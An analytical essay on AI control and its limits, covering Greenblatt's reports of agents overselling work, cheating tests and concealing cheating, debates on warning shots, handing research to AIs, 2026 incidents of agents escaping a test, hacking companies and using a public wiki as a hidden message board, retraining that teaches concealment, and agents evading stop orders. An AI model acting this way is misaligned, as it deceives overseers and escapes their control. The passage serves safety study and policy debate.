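Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, gives AI agents long, difficult tasks, often ones that no program can grade. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, he reports that the agents oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On some kinds of task, they cheated well over half the time. His account resembles Wentworth's description of slop.

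In one case, he asked an agent to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. Its summary presented the leftover code as a deliberate choice to keep the program compatible. When he asked directly whether it had made the change, it admitted that it hadn't.

In another case, several agents worked on the same problem in parallel, and he had a further agent compare and merge their solutions. One solution had scored better by blatantly cheating. The merging agent did not mention the cheating, but acknowledged it immediately when asked.

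Greenblatt, one of the leading researchers in AI control, suspects from his own work that training rewarded the agents for appearing to succeed, especially where graders could not easily check the result. Wentworth proposed the same mechanism. Greenblatt does not think the agents were pursuing a secret plan.

His account is one person's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have replaced. He also pushes agents to the limit of what they can do, which makes such behaviour more common. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures that show similar behaviour. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These tests also focus on situations where bad behaviour is most likely, so neither figure estimates how often it happens in everyday work.

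Having a second AI review the first one's work only partly solves the problem. Greenblatt found that reviewers often believed misleading write-ups, and sometimes missed the exact kind of cheating he had told them to look for. Measures he designed for two specific problems fixed about 80% of one and 50% of the other. He doubts a general-purpose system would have done as well.

He expects improvement where the work is easier to check. In April, he gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he had seen would greatly decrease within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely to persist on conceptual work where experts disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. If he is right on both points, AI will become much more reliable for ordinary users but improve far less at the research that safety depends on. People could then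 trust its research more than they should.

Greenblatt calls this future "Slopolis" and thinks it is the most likely situation around the time AI fully automates AI research. He says his concern is close to Wentworth's, though he is more hopeful that some company employees will notice the problem and be able to reduce it. He would worry much more about scheming if AIs began to reason in ways people couldn't read, which he thinks is likely to happen before that automation. The two sides therefore agree about slop more than their original exchange suggests, and differ mostly on how much scheming to expect alongside it.

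### Handing the work to AI

Greenblatt hopes that humans will only need to build AIs that are trustworthy and good enough to replace every human working on safety, but not superintelligent. Those AIs would then align their successors, so humans would not have to solve the alignment of superintelligence themselves or judge every step of an AI's solution.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from February 2026, sets out what deferring to AIs requires. The AIs must not be schemers, and they must make good strategic decisions and work carefully on vague, conceptual problems where nobody can check the results. Greenblatt would hand the work over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job demands, because he expects weaker AIs to be easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. Even AIs no cleverer than the best human experts might work more than 30 times as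 fast as those experts.

The first AIs would not have to be perfect if each generation made the next one wiser and more trustworthy. Suppose there are ten handovers between generations, each with a 5% chance of going wrong. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the risk instead starts at 5% and halves with each handover, the chance is about 90%. Greenblatt calls the condition in which AIs keep improving their successors in this way a "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach.

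He puts the chance that such AIs, given a good start, would manage the risks at perhaps more than 90%, even if their developer were only about a month ahead of its rivals. This assumes that people have already built AIs fit to take over. He says a rushed handover would be extremely dangerous, and he would much rather have more time.

Control can help people prepare for the handover by letting them use AIs they don't yet trust. It cannot make the handover itself safe, because full deference, as Greenblatt defines it, means that people would be in trouble if the AI were badly misaligned. They therefore need good evidence that the AI isn't badly misaligned, and much of that evidence will come from the kind of research that is hardest to check.

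Wentworth's objection is strongest here. A company that cannot tell good alignment research from slop may also be unable to tell whether an AI is ready to take over the research. Another researcher in the discussion replied that the immediate goal is only to build successors as trustworthy as humans, and that this is easier than aligning a superintelligence. He thinks scheming is perhaps the main thing that could make it hard. If he is right, control addresses one of the central obstacles to handing the research over to AI.

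Companies could also use AIs as researchers without handing all the research over to them. Carlsmith points out that humans can keep checking the work of AIs that match the best experts, and step in only when they see a problem. He even considers getting alignment research from known schemers, provided that people can verify the work thoroughly and have closed off other ways for the AIs to do harm. He finds the idea frightening and would want it to be temporary. It would work best for research that people can check with experiments or proofs, where control and good evaluation together could also do most to produce trustworthy research.

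### Speeding up the wrong research

One reader raised a different objection to Shlegeris, arguing that if control makes powerful AI more useful, companies will use that AI to build superintelligence faster as well as to study alignment.

Suppose alignment needs 20 years of work at the human pace and superintelligence needs 10. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, alignment takes two years and superintelligence takes one, so alignment still comes too late. Alignment research would finish first only if it sped up more than twice as much as capabilities research. But capabilities research may be more likely to get the larger speedup. Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI research and development is "pretty verifiable" and that AIs are especially good at it, partly because companies try so hard to make them good at it.

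Shlegeris agreed that the objection might be right, but said it applies to almost any measure that gives developers more options, and to most alignment plans that don't include a pause. He still thinks that developing ways to get more useful work from AI at a given level of risk is a good bet. Carlsmith adds that companies already spend so much on making AI more capable that safety researchers can add only a little. He also thinks these researchers can concentrate on using AI for safety work once it exists, without making it arrive sooner.

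Control may also help alignment research more than capabilities research by preventing sabotage. A scheming AI could find safety research easier to sabotage, because capabilities research has clearer measurements that make bad work easier to spot. One participant doubted that schemers would single out safety research, since a future superintelligence might wipe them out along with humanity, giving them a reason to want alignment solved, at least for their own purposes.

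The benefit to safety also depends on how a company divides its controlled AIs between tasks. If it assigns 95% of them to making the next model more capable and 5% to alignment, control protects 19 times as much work that adds to the problem as work that helps solve it.

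## Whether preventing small failures makes large ones worse

Successful control could also do harm. If it prevents the small failures that would have frightened people into acting, society may be unprepared for the dangerous ones. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit made this argument in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025), though he described it as mostly a guess about how events will play out.

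### Kulveit's argument

If alignment is going reasonably well, Kulveit thinks control makes little difference. His worry is about a world in which alignment is failing, and it has four steps:

1. Society already resists takeover by any single agent. Overthrowing the Chinese government, for example, is not easy. Most of the AIs that control could stop would therefore have failed anyway.
2. Without control, they would fail in public. Such an event could be a warning shot, a limited AI failure that is visible enough to prompt a serious response.
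3. With control, the same attempt ends inside the company, which has strong reasons to play it down. Kulveit expects vague statements that the safety systems "performed as designed".
4. Control does not stop the most capable AIs, so the largest failures still happen.

On this view, control prevents medium-sized failures, leaving only warnings that nobody heeds and full takeovers. Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back the floods of an ordinary decade but is too small for a fifty-year flood. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

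He also draws on aviation, where people in the field often knew about a problem, but states and international bodies acted only after it had killed someone. Before accidents led to public regulation of safety, some companies fixed a known fault and others did not.

### Greenblatt's reply

In the comments on the post, Greenblatt called this "a live concern" but doubted that it makes control harmful overall. Catching an AI in misconduct is itself evidence of misalignment. He would be surprised if the best way to alarm people were to avoid looking for misconduct, let the AI succeed, and hope the damage provokes a bigger reaction without adding as much risk.

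Greenblatt asked Kulveit which events would support the argument. Such an event must be one that control would prevent, must provoke a strong response, and must carry so little risk of catastrophe that the warning is worth having. The clearest example Greenblatt could think of was a weak AI that escapes, spreads a little and causes obvious damage, but has almost no chance of taking over. He thought this unlikely, because an AI that wants power has little reason to cause obvious damage before it has a good chance of winning.

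The failures Greenblatt fears most would not be visible from outside the company, so only the company could catch them. An AI might start an unmonitored copy of itself internally, sabotage research or manipulate the staff. Escape is the one case in which catching the AI later might cause much more alarm, and he thinks even an escape could easily go unnoticed.

Greenblatt also values control for the harm it prevents. If an AI is secretly using much of a company's computing power, the company's alignment research probably won't save it. He said he would be much less enthusiastic about control if its only benefit were evidence.

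### Who learns of a stopped failure

Kulveit objected to the word "we" in the claim that we get evidence when control catches an AI, because a company's safety team and the public are different audiences. He asked whether Greenblatt expected any company to shut down after catching its new model sabotaging its work, and said he himself did not expect strong action.

They also expect different kinds of failure. Kulveit expects accidents to range smoothly from small to large, and thinks even quite clever AIs will make mistakes when they try to hide. Greenblatt expects few public accidents until it is too late, partly because he gives more weight to rapid progress. They also disagreed about Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that unsettled users in 2023. Kulveit saw it as an early demonstration, one that proper controls would have prevented, while Greenblatt doubted that it had done much to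 motivate society.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on publicity. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a public warning and 15% with one. Without control, the chance of a warning is 60%. Control lowers that chance to 20% by stopping two-thirds of the failures that would have served as warnings, but it also directly prevents one in ten catastrophes.

| Situation | Risk of catastrophe |
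|---|---|
| No control | 17.0% |
| Control, and the company keeps stopped failures secret | 17.1% |
| Control, and the company publishes them, with half the effect of a public failure | 16.2% |
| Control, and publication has the full effect | 15.3% |

Control does very slightly more harm than good if the company publishes nothing, but it helps if the company publishes. If the chance of a public warning shot is only 10% without control, which is closer to Greenblatt's view, control lowers the risk from 19.5% to 18% even when it prevents every warning shot and the company publishes nothing.

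Aviation offers an example of the harm secrecy can do. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines, and about six weeks later TWA flight 514 hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976, the American authorities started a confidential system, run by NASA, for crews to report near misses. Kulveit is right that a near miss known to one company did not protect the others, and that deaths came before the reform. But the reform was to share near misses, and airlines can do that while still preventing as many accidents as possible.

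Another participant objected that it seemed "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. Kulveit answered that he was not asking anyone to create warning shots. The critic replied that Kulveit was still advising people not to prevent them, and compared this to refusing to protect houses already by the river because more people might build there.

Someone also asked Kulveit whether he would favour openly releasing the weights of AIs that can automate whole fields of research. If an escape is useful as a warning, releasing the weights should be even more useful, and it would also help outside researchers. But it could lead to many deaths and make a later slowdown unworkable. Anyone who opposes releasing the weights for those reasons has a similar reason to prevent escapes.

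### The doomed climber

A more general version of the worry applies to AI safety as a whole. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death. The three philosophers apply the same reasoning to AI:

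1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will occur at some point.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. **Comparison.** With safety measures, AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. **Common decency.** People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because a reader who finds the conclusion repugnant must decide which premise to reject.

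Preventing early failures can make the first one that does happen much worse. Suppose the chance of a failure each year is q, and the damage a failure would do doubles every year. If q is above 50%, the expected damage from the first failure is q/(2q − 1) times that of a failure in the first year. A safety measure that cuts q from 80% to 60% raises this multiple from 1.3 to 3. If q is 50% or lower, the expected damage in this model is infinite, although real damage presumably has a limit.

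The argument does not count against sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not grow more dangerous over time. Control is much more like the chalk. Its purpose is to let companies use AIs that would otherwise be too dangerous to run, so the comparison premise is plausible. Cappelen and colleagues consider three ways out:

| Response | Premise it rejects | A difficulty they raise |
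|---|---|---|
| Optimism: safety will improve faster than danger grows | Certain failure | Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable they can get |
| Mitigation: people can limit the damage of a failure | Getting worse | Undoing damage takes far more precision than causing it, and nobody can undo a death |
| Holism: the first failure is not all that matters | Comparison | If safety makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too |

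Even if AI strengthens safety as fast as it increases danger on average, as some hope, safety will sometimes fall behind, and a lapse does more harm the later it happens.

Optimism therefore requires the chance of failure to fall faster than the potential damage grows. If the chance halves each year while the damage doubles, the expected harm is the same every year and the total keeps growing. But the climber is doomed only because the story gives her nowhere to stop. Defenders of control hope to reach a point where AIs are trustworthy enough to take over the safety work. Control, like the climber's chalk, is sensible if there is a fair chance of reaching a stopping point.

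In another example, Cappelen and colleagues weaken their own case against mitigation by accepting that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea even if the climber goes higher. Handles make a fall less likely, and a falling climber can grab them to slow her descent. Some control measures are similar. Limits on an agent's access and a working emergency shutdown make breaches rarer and reduce the harm from those that still happen.

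Their reply to holism is the least convincing, because it treats each climb as a repeat of the last, when a fall may change how people conduct the next climb or whether they allow one. In a footnote, they consider the idea that a first failure *with* safety measures would be bad enough to end all climbing, whereas a first failure without them would be too mild to do so. They find this somewhat naive but admit they have no conclusive argument against it. Kulveit's case depends on nearly the opposite, that medium-sized failures are enough to make people act.

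### What followed the incidents of 2026

The events of 2026 are the best test so far. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked other companies. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down, and would let the government order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm (Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

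A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the letter asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one ever becomes necessary. It did not call for an immediate slowdown.

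The signatories said competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the hack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a shared framework for pacing development.

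OpenAI paused part of its model development, but released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after the disclosure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

Congress produced many proposals that autumn. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders backed a permanent ban on superintelligence. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. By the end of September, the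 Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

Regulators could act without a new law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC had begun its inquiry that summer.

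On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants an agreement in 2027 through the G20, a group of major economies. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

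By 4 December, three serious bills on advanced AI were before Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would let the government block dangerous models, and they consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would allow a government body to limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if the Act had passed on 4 December, they would not have applied until mid-2028.

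### Why both sides can claim 2026

Kulveit can point out that the July hack killed nobody but led to a bill within two days and a mass letter within a week. It also nearly met the conditions that Greenblatt had thought events would rarely meet. If OpenAI had monitored the tests and stopped the agents in time, the public might have heard little about it.

Companies did keep other failures quiet. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and that the company apparently knew for months before telling the public. Anthropic removed every detail of one incident from its August risk report.

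Greenblatt can reply that the agents were cheating on a test. An AI seeking power would have had more reason to avoid notice, so the hack does not show that the most dangerous failures will be visible. The wiki also supports his view, because the episode did not become news until September even though the wiki was on the public internet.

Evidence from inside OpenAI also alarmed people without any new damage. According to Platformer, public concern about the hack revived in late August, when outside investigators, including Greenblatt, published their 91-page report. That counts in favour of detection and disclosure, although people may have cared about the report only because the hack had a real victim.

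The hack cannot explain the whole reaction. According to Axios, an earlier announcement by Anthropic, in April, of how well Claude Mythos could find hidden security flaws pushed the Trump administration into the role of gatekeeper for new models. In early June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause AI development. Moran introduced a bill on incident reporting in late June, before the disclosure, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Burnham also had another motive. He told a parliamentary committee that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

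Nobody can observe what would have happened if the monitors had worked in July, so the year's events can't settle the argument. They do show that a limited failure can quickly get powerful people's attention. Kulveit's argument also depends on their response making the next failure less likely, and the year's events are much weaker evidence for that. The clearest changes so far are OpenAI's own repairs and, as Hashim and colleagues report, a White House deadline of 31 December for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors. Lieu has stressed that his bill would not slow companies down as they build their models.

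The doomed climber analogy is also weak as a prediction. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so by their standard AI has not yet failed. Under a looser definition, events in 2026 give some support to the premise that later failures are worse. In tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the July hack. If better monitoring had only postponed the first public breakout by a few months, the breakout might have involved agents able to do far more damage. But OpenAI also extended its monitoring because of the hack, which is the kind of learning from failure that Cappelen and colleagues doubt can keep up.

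### Stopping failures without hiding them

Kulveit's objection is strongest against a company that both stops a failure and decides who hears about it. A law could take that decision away from the company. According to Tom's Hardware, the AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to report certain incidents to the government within 15 days. These include a model concealing a capability from monitoring or sabotaging a lawful order to shut down, as well as events that kill people or cause great economic damage. Developers would therefore have to report some failures they had stopped, even if nobody was hurt. The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies.

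Reports to the government may not reach the public, and a report of a foiled escape may move fewer people than a real victim does. A company might also argue that an attempt it blocked was never a loss of control. But even imperfect reporting would provide part of the warning that an accident would give, without anyone being harmed. As Platformer points out, nothing obliged OpenAI to publish as much as it did about what happened in July.

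## How much a safety strategy can rely on control

How much a company should rely on control to stop failures depends on the role control plays in its plans. Control can be the main reason for believing that a system is safe, a backup in case alignment fails, or a way to gain time.

### Three roles

A developer that relies mainly on control to argue that a system is safe needs the strictest evidence. The measures have to hold against a model that tries hard to beat them and chooses when to act. Shlegeris gave figures for such a standard in his January 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*. In what he calls the "safety case" regime, a developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than a 5% chance if the model tries fairly hard to subvert the measures.

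Even this regime relies partly on evidence about the model's motives. Suppose a model escapes only if it tries, and the control measures just meet the 5% limit. The overall chance of escape stays below 1% only if the chance that the model tries is below 20%, because 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. The developer therefore also needs enough evidence to be more than 80% confident that the model won't try. Shlegeris doubts that developers under competitive pressure will hold themselves to this standard.

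Redwood comes closest to defending control as the main safeguard, but only for early transformative AI. Anthropic's August risk report instead relies mostly on evidence that its models are not badly misaligned.

Google DeepMind treats control as a backup in case alignment fails. Song and colleagues base their research agenda on a similar idea, defence in depth, in which control after deployment is one of three layers, alongside risk assessment and trustworthy development. A backup can be much weaker than a main safeguard. If a developer is 95% sure that a model is aligned, control measures that would stop four out of five misaligned models reduce the risk from 5% to 1%. But the developer has to measure how well control works against a misaligned model that passed the alignment tests, and such a model is probably better than most at hiding.

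Greenblatt and Shlegeris mainly defend control as a way to gain time. The measures then have to work only for a limited period and on models up to a certain level of ability, but somebody has to use that time well.

### What bought time is for

If a company controls a model for six months and uses that time to train a stronger one, it faces the same problem in a more dangerous form. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, have drafted a plan for using the time better. They call it very rough, and another writer has reorganised it in a *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*.

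In their plan, the leading company makes its AIs more capable until they could take over AI research and safety work if they were also trustworthy. It then stops making them more capable and uses most of its lead over competitors to make them trustworthy. It saves the rest of the lead for the AIs, which will also need time to proceed safely after they take over the work.

Pausing this late is risky because the company has to control increasingly capable models until then, but more capable AIs do safety research faster. Suppose a company can pause for six months. If it pauses when AI makes safety research three times as fast, it gets 18 months' worth of work. If it waits until AI makes the research ten times as fast, it gets five years' worth. If the extra work raises the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 60%, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a catastrophe before the pause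 is below one in three, because 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The numbers are invented, but they show why Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some risk of losing control early on, and why they want good control measures to keep that risk small.

The bargain fails if the company never pauses, because it has then taken the risk for little benefit. Greenblatt and Larsen expect something like this. They think companies will keep scaling past the point where they should stop, while still having humans make the decisions out of a misplaced wish to stay involved. They expect that humans will eventually be too slow to follow events, and that AIs will be running the company's research without anyone having decided that they should.

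A plan can end without putting AIs in charge of safety. The roadmap also discusses letting competitors overtake the company while it gives them its safety research, though Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives would resist this. Another option is to use controlled AIs to develop whole-brain emulation, a way of running human minds on computers. The roadmap's very low-confidence guess is that this would take three to five years of enormous effort. A company that chose this option might develop the most capable AI it could still control. It would reach that limit when its control measures could no longer contain the AI, or when they became too burdensome to justify for the work the AI did.

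Controlled AIs could also help extend the time. They might design equipment that lets countries check whether others are keeping an agreement, or produce demonstrations of danger that make governments more willing to slow down.

### How the role changes with political will

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap belongs to a set of plans that run from A to D, in order of how much the people in power are willing to do about the risk. Each leaves control with a different role:

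| Plan | Political will | Main role of control |
|---|---|---|
| A | Major powers agree to slow down and check each other | Backup while developers proceed slowly |
| B | A government will go as far as sabotaging foreign rivals | Buys time alongside the government's efforts |
| C | A responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months and will spend some of that lead on safety | Buys a few months for safety research |
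| D | The leading company carries on regardless of its safety team | Limits damage with whatever the team can install |

The AI Futures Project published its version of Plan A in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" in which the United States and China would agree to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the plan, calls a joint regulatory regime with China its linchpin. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project presents the plan as a proposal, not a forecast. He wants the decade partly to solve alignment, and Axios adds that it would give governments time to work out policy.

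Under Plan A, the agreement provides most of the available time. If a developer no longer has enough evidence that its control measures work, it can stop and gather more without falling behind a competitor.

Greenblatt and Larsen say a company following Plan C would have to proceed in some situations where the risk is substantial, because waiting long would let a less careful rival take the lead. They call a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of the plan, and they expect real companies to do something even less reasonable. A safety strategy therefore relies most heavily on control when there is the least time to test the control measures.

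Poor security complicates the choice of when to slow down. If foreign rivals advance mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, they slow down when the leader does, so the leader loses little of its lead by slowing down early. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that American companies in this position might go only as fast as their Chinese rivals would on their own.

### Ten people and a small budget

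Shlegeris's essay describes a situation close to Plan D. An AI company talks about risk in general but does not take misalignment seriously, though ten of its employees do. These employees have little political capital, so their main protection is that leaving them alone is easier than firing them.

Any measures the ten introduce have to use few resources, and Shlegeris imagines them having about 3% of the company's computing power. The measures also can't make other people's work harder, because the company will reverse any that do. He therefore favours control techniques that keep the complicated parts inside one team. The ten could also collect evidence of danger and do alignment research. He thinks they could reduce the company's risk substantially if they were really thoughtful.

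Outsiders could help them. Shlegeris suggests that if the careless company is well ahead of the rest, more responsible companies should perhaps concentrate on safety research it can adopt, even if that means doing less to reduce the risks from their own models.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that almost every useful measure disturbs other people's work, since even asking colleagues for information takes up their time. The best exception he could think of was a monitor that reviews the actions of internal agents afterwards, without delaying them. Such a monitor can reveal a slow attack, but it reviews actions too late to stop a fast one. Shah also thought the team's share of computing power would probably be closer to 0.3%, although he believed useful safety work was possible with that.

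Other readers pointed out that the company might keep its teams from sharing information, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most advanced work into a small secret group. It might also forbid the ten from publishing their evidence. Control on this budget is much better than nothing, but it wouldn't give anyone outside the company good reason to believe its models are safe.

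### After a company catches a system

When a monitor stops an attempted breach, the model and all its other copies still have the disposition that led to the attempt. The training process that produced that disposition is also still in place, so detection reduces the danger only through what people do in response.

A caught attempt is also evidence that others were missed. If monitors catch a fraction d of all attempts, they miss an average of (1 − d)/d attempts for each one they catch. That is one missed attempt for every nine caught if monitors catch 90% of attempts, and four for every one caught if they catch 20%. A company whose monitors catch few attempts should therefore assume that they missed earlier ones, and search its records for those before doing anything else.

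It then has three main options. It can stop using the model, retrain it, or keep using it under tighter restrictions.

Stopping use of a model is the safest way to deal with that model, but the company then needs a replacement. If the replacement takes three months to train, a company with a year's lead still has nine months left, but a company with a one-month lead falls behind. The replacement may also be no better if the company trains it on the same data with the same rewards.

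Retraining is cheaper, but it can teach a model to hide its misconduct rather than stop. Suppose retraining has a 70% chance of removing a bad disposition, a 20% chance of making the model conceal it and a 10% chance of changing nothing. If nothing has changed, the monitors soon catch the model again. If they catch nothing, the chance that the model is hiding a bad disposition is 0.2/(0.7 + 0.2), or about 22%. The absence of further detections is therefore poor evidence that retraining worked, and the company needs another way to tell whether the model has changed.

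If the company continues under restrictions, it can no longer count on the model being aligned. Control, previously a backup, becomes the main reason for believing the system is safe. A company that tested its control measures only well enough for a backup will lack the evidence it needs. In the 2024 AXRP interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt also said that carrying on after catching an AI in egregious misconduct seems "much more morally fraught" than using control before then.

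Companies have a good reason not to delete a model they withdraw. Greenblatt and Larsen think AIs caught scheming after ordinary training would probably be the best subjects for research on scheming, because AIs trained to imitate schemers may behave quite differently from real ones. A company can keep the weights in isolation and study the model without giving it any work.

OpenAI committed in advance to a 30-minute rule for severe alerts, but the rule does not settle whether a model that has attempted a breach will be put back into use. OpenAI decided to pause training after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic also decided to suspend live internet access in its tests after an incident. A company that waits for an incident before deciding what to do may have to make that decision just before a launch.

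An order to stop also has to take effect. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, tested this with 900 risky tasks, each with a restriction or control condition that the agent was supposed to obey. Agents running on GPT-5.2 continued the forbidden course of action in 63% of cases. Two sets of publicly available safeguards lowered this only to 58% and 59%. The agents often acknowledged the restriction and then looked for another route to the same goal.

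GPT-5.2 is well behind the best models of December 2026, and many of the tasks came from techniques for tricking models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current agent would ignore its own developer. They do show that a stop order sent to an agent only as text is unreliable, because the agent may weigh it against other considerations. An operator can end the agent's process or withdraw its permissions without the agent's agreement.

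### What control costs

Most control measures make AI less useful. If checks reduce a company's research output by 20%, six months of work takes seven and a half months. That six-week delay would erase a one-month lead over competitors but only a small part of a one-year lead.

Some control measures save effort, and a company will readily keep these. For example, according to *ControlConf 2026*, Anthropic's Claude Code now has a mode in which a model decides which of an agent's actions to permit, so users no longer have to approve every command. Measures that slow everyone down to prevent an event nobody has seen are harder to keep, and Shlegeris expects a careless company to reverse them.

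False confidence could do more harm than lost output. Control measures that stop 80% of breaches cut the risk to a fifth, but if a company then feels safe enough to take five times as much risk, the benefit is gone. It could do this by giving agents wider access, testing alignment less carefully or deploying a more capable model. Control is meant to allow some of this extra risk-taking, but it becomes a mistake when the company overestimates its measures. If it believes they stop 95% of breaches when they stop 80%, and takes 20 times as much risk in response, it ends up with four times the risk it would have had with no measures at all.

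### The moral objection

If AI systems have interests, controlling them may also wrong them. Long, Sebo and Sims argued in 2025 that safety and AI welfare may conflict. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the practices that earlier work on AI welfare presumes to be harmful: confining, monitoring, modifying and shutting down an AI. All four are standard tools of oversight. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) adds that many safety tests work by deceiving a model about its situation.

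A reader of Wentworth's essay raised a similar worry about using surveillance and what amounted to slavery to get work from large numbers of misaligned AIs. Greenblatt was very sympathetic, but replied that the measures he has in mind seem morally problematic only if it is bad to frustrate an AI's desire to take over. He thinks the situation is already bad if an AI does not want to work for people even for the pay they can offer, and that control doesn't make it notably worse, though it does weaken the AI's negotiating position.

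His reply is persuasive about access limits and about monitoring an agent's work, which resemble measures many employees accept. An AI that has no wish to steal its own weights loses little when it can't. The reply is less persuasive about deception, modification and shutdown, because these could harm even an AI with innocent wishes. Control applies the same measures to every model, including well-meaning ones. Employees, unlike most AIs, also agree to monitoring when they take a job and can leave if they dislike it.

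Greenblatt and Shlegeris have proposed asking for that agreement. In the AXRP interview, Shlegeris suggested offering AIs a share of the company's equity. The company would hand over the equity after about ten years, when people could analyse the records better and confirm that the AI had never tried to sabotage their work. He argued that an AI able to scheme could also negotiate, because scheming requires it to understand its situation and let its desires direct what it writes, and an AI that can do this can also say what it wants when asked.

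This leaves out an AI that has preferences but cannot express them. Greenblatt compared such an AI to a helpless prisoner, and called its situation a serious ethical problem but not much of a scheming risk. He thought ordinary alignment methods leave the same problem unsolved. Shlegeris thought there was perhaps a couple of percent chance of a moral catastrophe drastically worse than factory farming if AI companies carry on as they are. Greenblatt wasn't sure he agreed.

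Paying AIs might also improve safety, because a scheming AI that accepted a deal could reveal its misalignment and give researchers evidence they would otherwise lack. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* sets out doubts about such deals. Nobody knows whether models truly want anything, or whether a deal would be with a single conversation or something longer-lasting. An AI would also have to believe the offer. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the company will pay in ten years' time, a reward it values at 50 is worth only 5 when it decides whether to cooperate.

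*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* argues that safety researchers have their own reason to study AI welfare, because any states in AIs that work like distress or satisfaction will affect how they behave, whether or not the AIs are conscious. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* raises a more specific concern, that an agent that thinks monitoring or shutdown harms other agents may have a motive to shield them. This would be dangerous where one model monitors another. Nobody has yet established that current models do this, and caring about others could also make agents safer.

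### What would make reliance more defensible

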